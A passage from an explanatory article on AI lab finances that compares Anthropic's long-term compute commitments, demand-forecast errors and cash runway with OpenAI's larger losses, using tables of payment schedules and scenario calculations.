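Like these firms, AI labs choose their capacity before they know what price they can charge. The comparison works less well when labs have spare capacity, because a lab with idle chips gains from almost any sale above its running costs and so has a strong reason to undercut its rivals. The price cuts of autumn 2026 may have been an early sign of this, although cheaper inference could also explain them. A gross margin of one-third would also be too low for Amodei's lab, which spends half its compute on research and needs a margin above 50%.

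### How wrong the forecasts have been

Almost nobody has forecast demand for AI well, which is a problem for labs if their profit depends on it. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion of annualized revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two labs passed $100 billion in July. By the end of October they were at about $131 billion, assuming OpenAI's revenue was flat that month. That is 46% more than the superforecasters had expected for the end of December.

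Todd found that AI experts forecast more accurately than superforecasters but also expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Company leaders order the compute, so if they order what they expect to need, Amodei's argument implies that they will usually have somewhat too much and make less money than they planned. Anthropic avoided this in early 2026 by deliberately ordering for less than the tenfold growth it had seen before.

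A single lab's revenue is harder to forecast than the industry's, because customers who move from OpenAI to Anthropic can make both companies' forecasts badly wrong without changing the industry total. OpenAI's revenue grew by almost half in the third quarter, but its annualized revenue at the end of November was almost 20% below its internal plan, according to leaked figures that the *Wall Street Journal* reported on December 3. A shortfall of that size would cut the profit of the lab in Amodei's example from $50 billion to $20 billion.

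Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue is more reliable because businesses are less fickle than consumers. There is some reason to doubt this. Most of Anthropic's revenue rises and falls with use, and in the summer of 2026 its largest customers' spending nearly stopped growing within weeks. A $20-a-month ChatGPT subscription brings in much less money, but the amount doesn't change with use.

### Long contracts for compute, short ones for customers

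Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. Earlier press figures ranged from $475 billion to about $800 billion because they counted different contracts and because, as Rijo noted at the time, the first version of the filing left the total blank. The total was also still growing, and Rijo reports that Anthropic's stated commitment to Google's cloud rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the two filings.

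MarketWatch reports when the payments fall due, which matters more than the total:

| Period | Payments due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 – September 2027 | $69.8 billion | $70 billion |
| October 2027 – December 2030 | $377.7 billion | $116 billion |
| 2031 – 2045 | $447.9 billion | $30 billion |

The second half of the commitments is therefore spread over about fifteen years, at $30 billion a year. Anthropic was already spending on compute at a rate of $39 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, so the danger is in the years before 2031.

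吕 reports that about $213.8 billion of the total is conditional. Anthropic or its partners can cancel some of these deals before they take effect, and others depend on a partner raising money, finishing a building or getting a permit. These conditions offer only limited protection against weak demand. A partner might fail to build a data center just when Anthropic needs it, and Anthropic would then have to return to expensive short-term rentals. Anthropic warned investors that tighter credit could delay or shrink this capacity or make it more expensive.

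Anthropic's customers have committed to far less spending than Anthropic has. Their contracts mostly let them use less, or leave, with little or no notice. Kahn puts the backlog at about $10.8 billion in June 2026, which is 15% of the compute payments due in the year from October and about 1% of all its commitments. Anthropic has been offering lower token prices to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. These contracts reduce the mismatch, but the discounts reduce Anthropic's margin.

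In the third quarter, compute cost Anthropic 58% of its revenue. To keep that share while paying $69.8 billion for compute between October 2026 and September 2027, Anthropic would need about $120 billion of revenue over the same period, roughly one and a half times what its October run rate would bring in. From late 2027 to 2030, it would need about $200 billion a year. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, similarly concludes that annual revenue has to grow to hundreds of billions of dollars.

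Missing these targets wouldn't bankrupt Anthropic quickly, because it has an unusually large reserve. Nolan reports that it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Suppose its revenue stayed at $81 billion a year from then on, it paid the commitments evenly within each period, and its other cash costs were $20 billion a year, a little more than in the third quarter.

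| | Revenue stays at $81 billion a year | Revenue falls by a third, to $54 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Cash used, October 2026 – September 2027 | $9 billion | $36 billion |
| Cash used per year after that | $55 billion | $82 billion |
| When the reserve runs out | spring 2030 | early 2029 |

The calculation includes the credit line, which is optimistic because banks might not renew it for a shrinking company, but it also makes the pessimistic assumption that Anthropic would raise no more money and renegotiate nothing. Still, it supports Amodei's claim in February that things would have to go "pretty badly" before Anthropic was in financial trouble, at least for the next two years or so.

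The long contracts partly address the third quarter's problem. Nolan reports that many of them are for Anthropic Direct, dedicated infrastructure that the company expects to replace short-term compute at a lower cost. This should raise Anthropic's margins if demand keeps growing. But if demand is weaker than expected, Anthropic must keep paying for this compute until the 2030s or 2040s, whereas it could have given up the short-term compute at short notice.

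### OpenAI's larger losses

OpenAI loses far more than Anthropic. In 2025 it had revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter that relies on accounts obtained by the writer Ed Zitron and verified by the *Financial Times*. OpenAI therefore spent $2.60 for every dollar it earned. Anthropic spent $1.04 in the first nine months of 2026. (As at Anthropic, OpenAI's net loss was much larger than its operating loss, at $60.4 billion.)

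The losses continued in 2026. OpenAI's reported operating loss for one quarter was $13.5 billion, about 24 times Anthropic's third-quarter loss, and its reported cash use for the year is about $45 billion. Four quarters of losses that size would total $54 billion, so part of the operating loss is probably stock pay and other non-cash costs.

Free users are one reason for the difference. OpenAI serves more than a billion of them and earns little from advertising to them. If the lab in Amodei's example had to spend $20 billion of its $50 billion inference budget on free users, the remaining $30 billion would bring in $90 billion of revenue. The planned $50 billion profit would become a $10 billion loss, even with a perfect forecast. The lab would lose money if free users took more than a third of its inference.

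Serving free users can still be worthwhile, because some later subscribe or persuade their employers to buy. But the company pays for that service immediately and recovers the cost slowly from those who subscribe.

OpenAI has also ordered enough compute for much higher sales than it has now. In November 2025, its commitments were about $1.4 trillion, or 28 times its annualized revenue a year later. Anthropic's $895.4 billion is about 11 times its annualized revenue in October 2026. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's total may have changed since then and the contracts run for different lengths of time. But if OpenAI's sales stay below plan as its new data centers open, it will be like the lab in Amodei's example that overestimated demand.

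Forecasting errors can't explain all of OpenAI's losses, however, because it expected to lose money. In November 2025, Fortune reported that OpenAI planned for annual losses through 2028 and a profit by 2030. A lab can choose to serve a billion people for free, or to spend more on research than its revenue covers, if it believes this will make it more valuable later.

A loss-making lab depends on its investors. 吕 reports that by early November 2026 OpenAI had lowered the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, and the valuation it sought from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. At OpenAI's reported rate of spending, $20 billion would last a little over five months.
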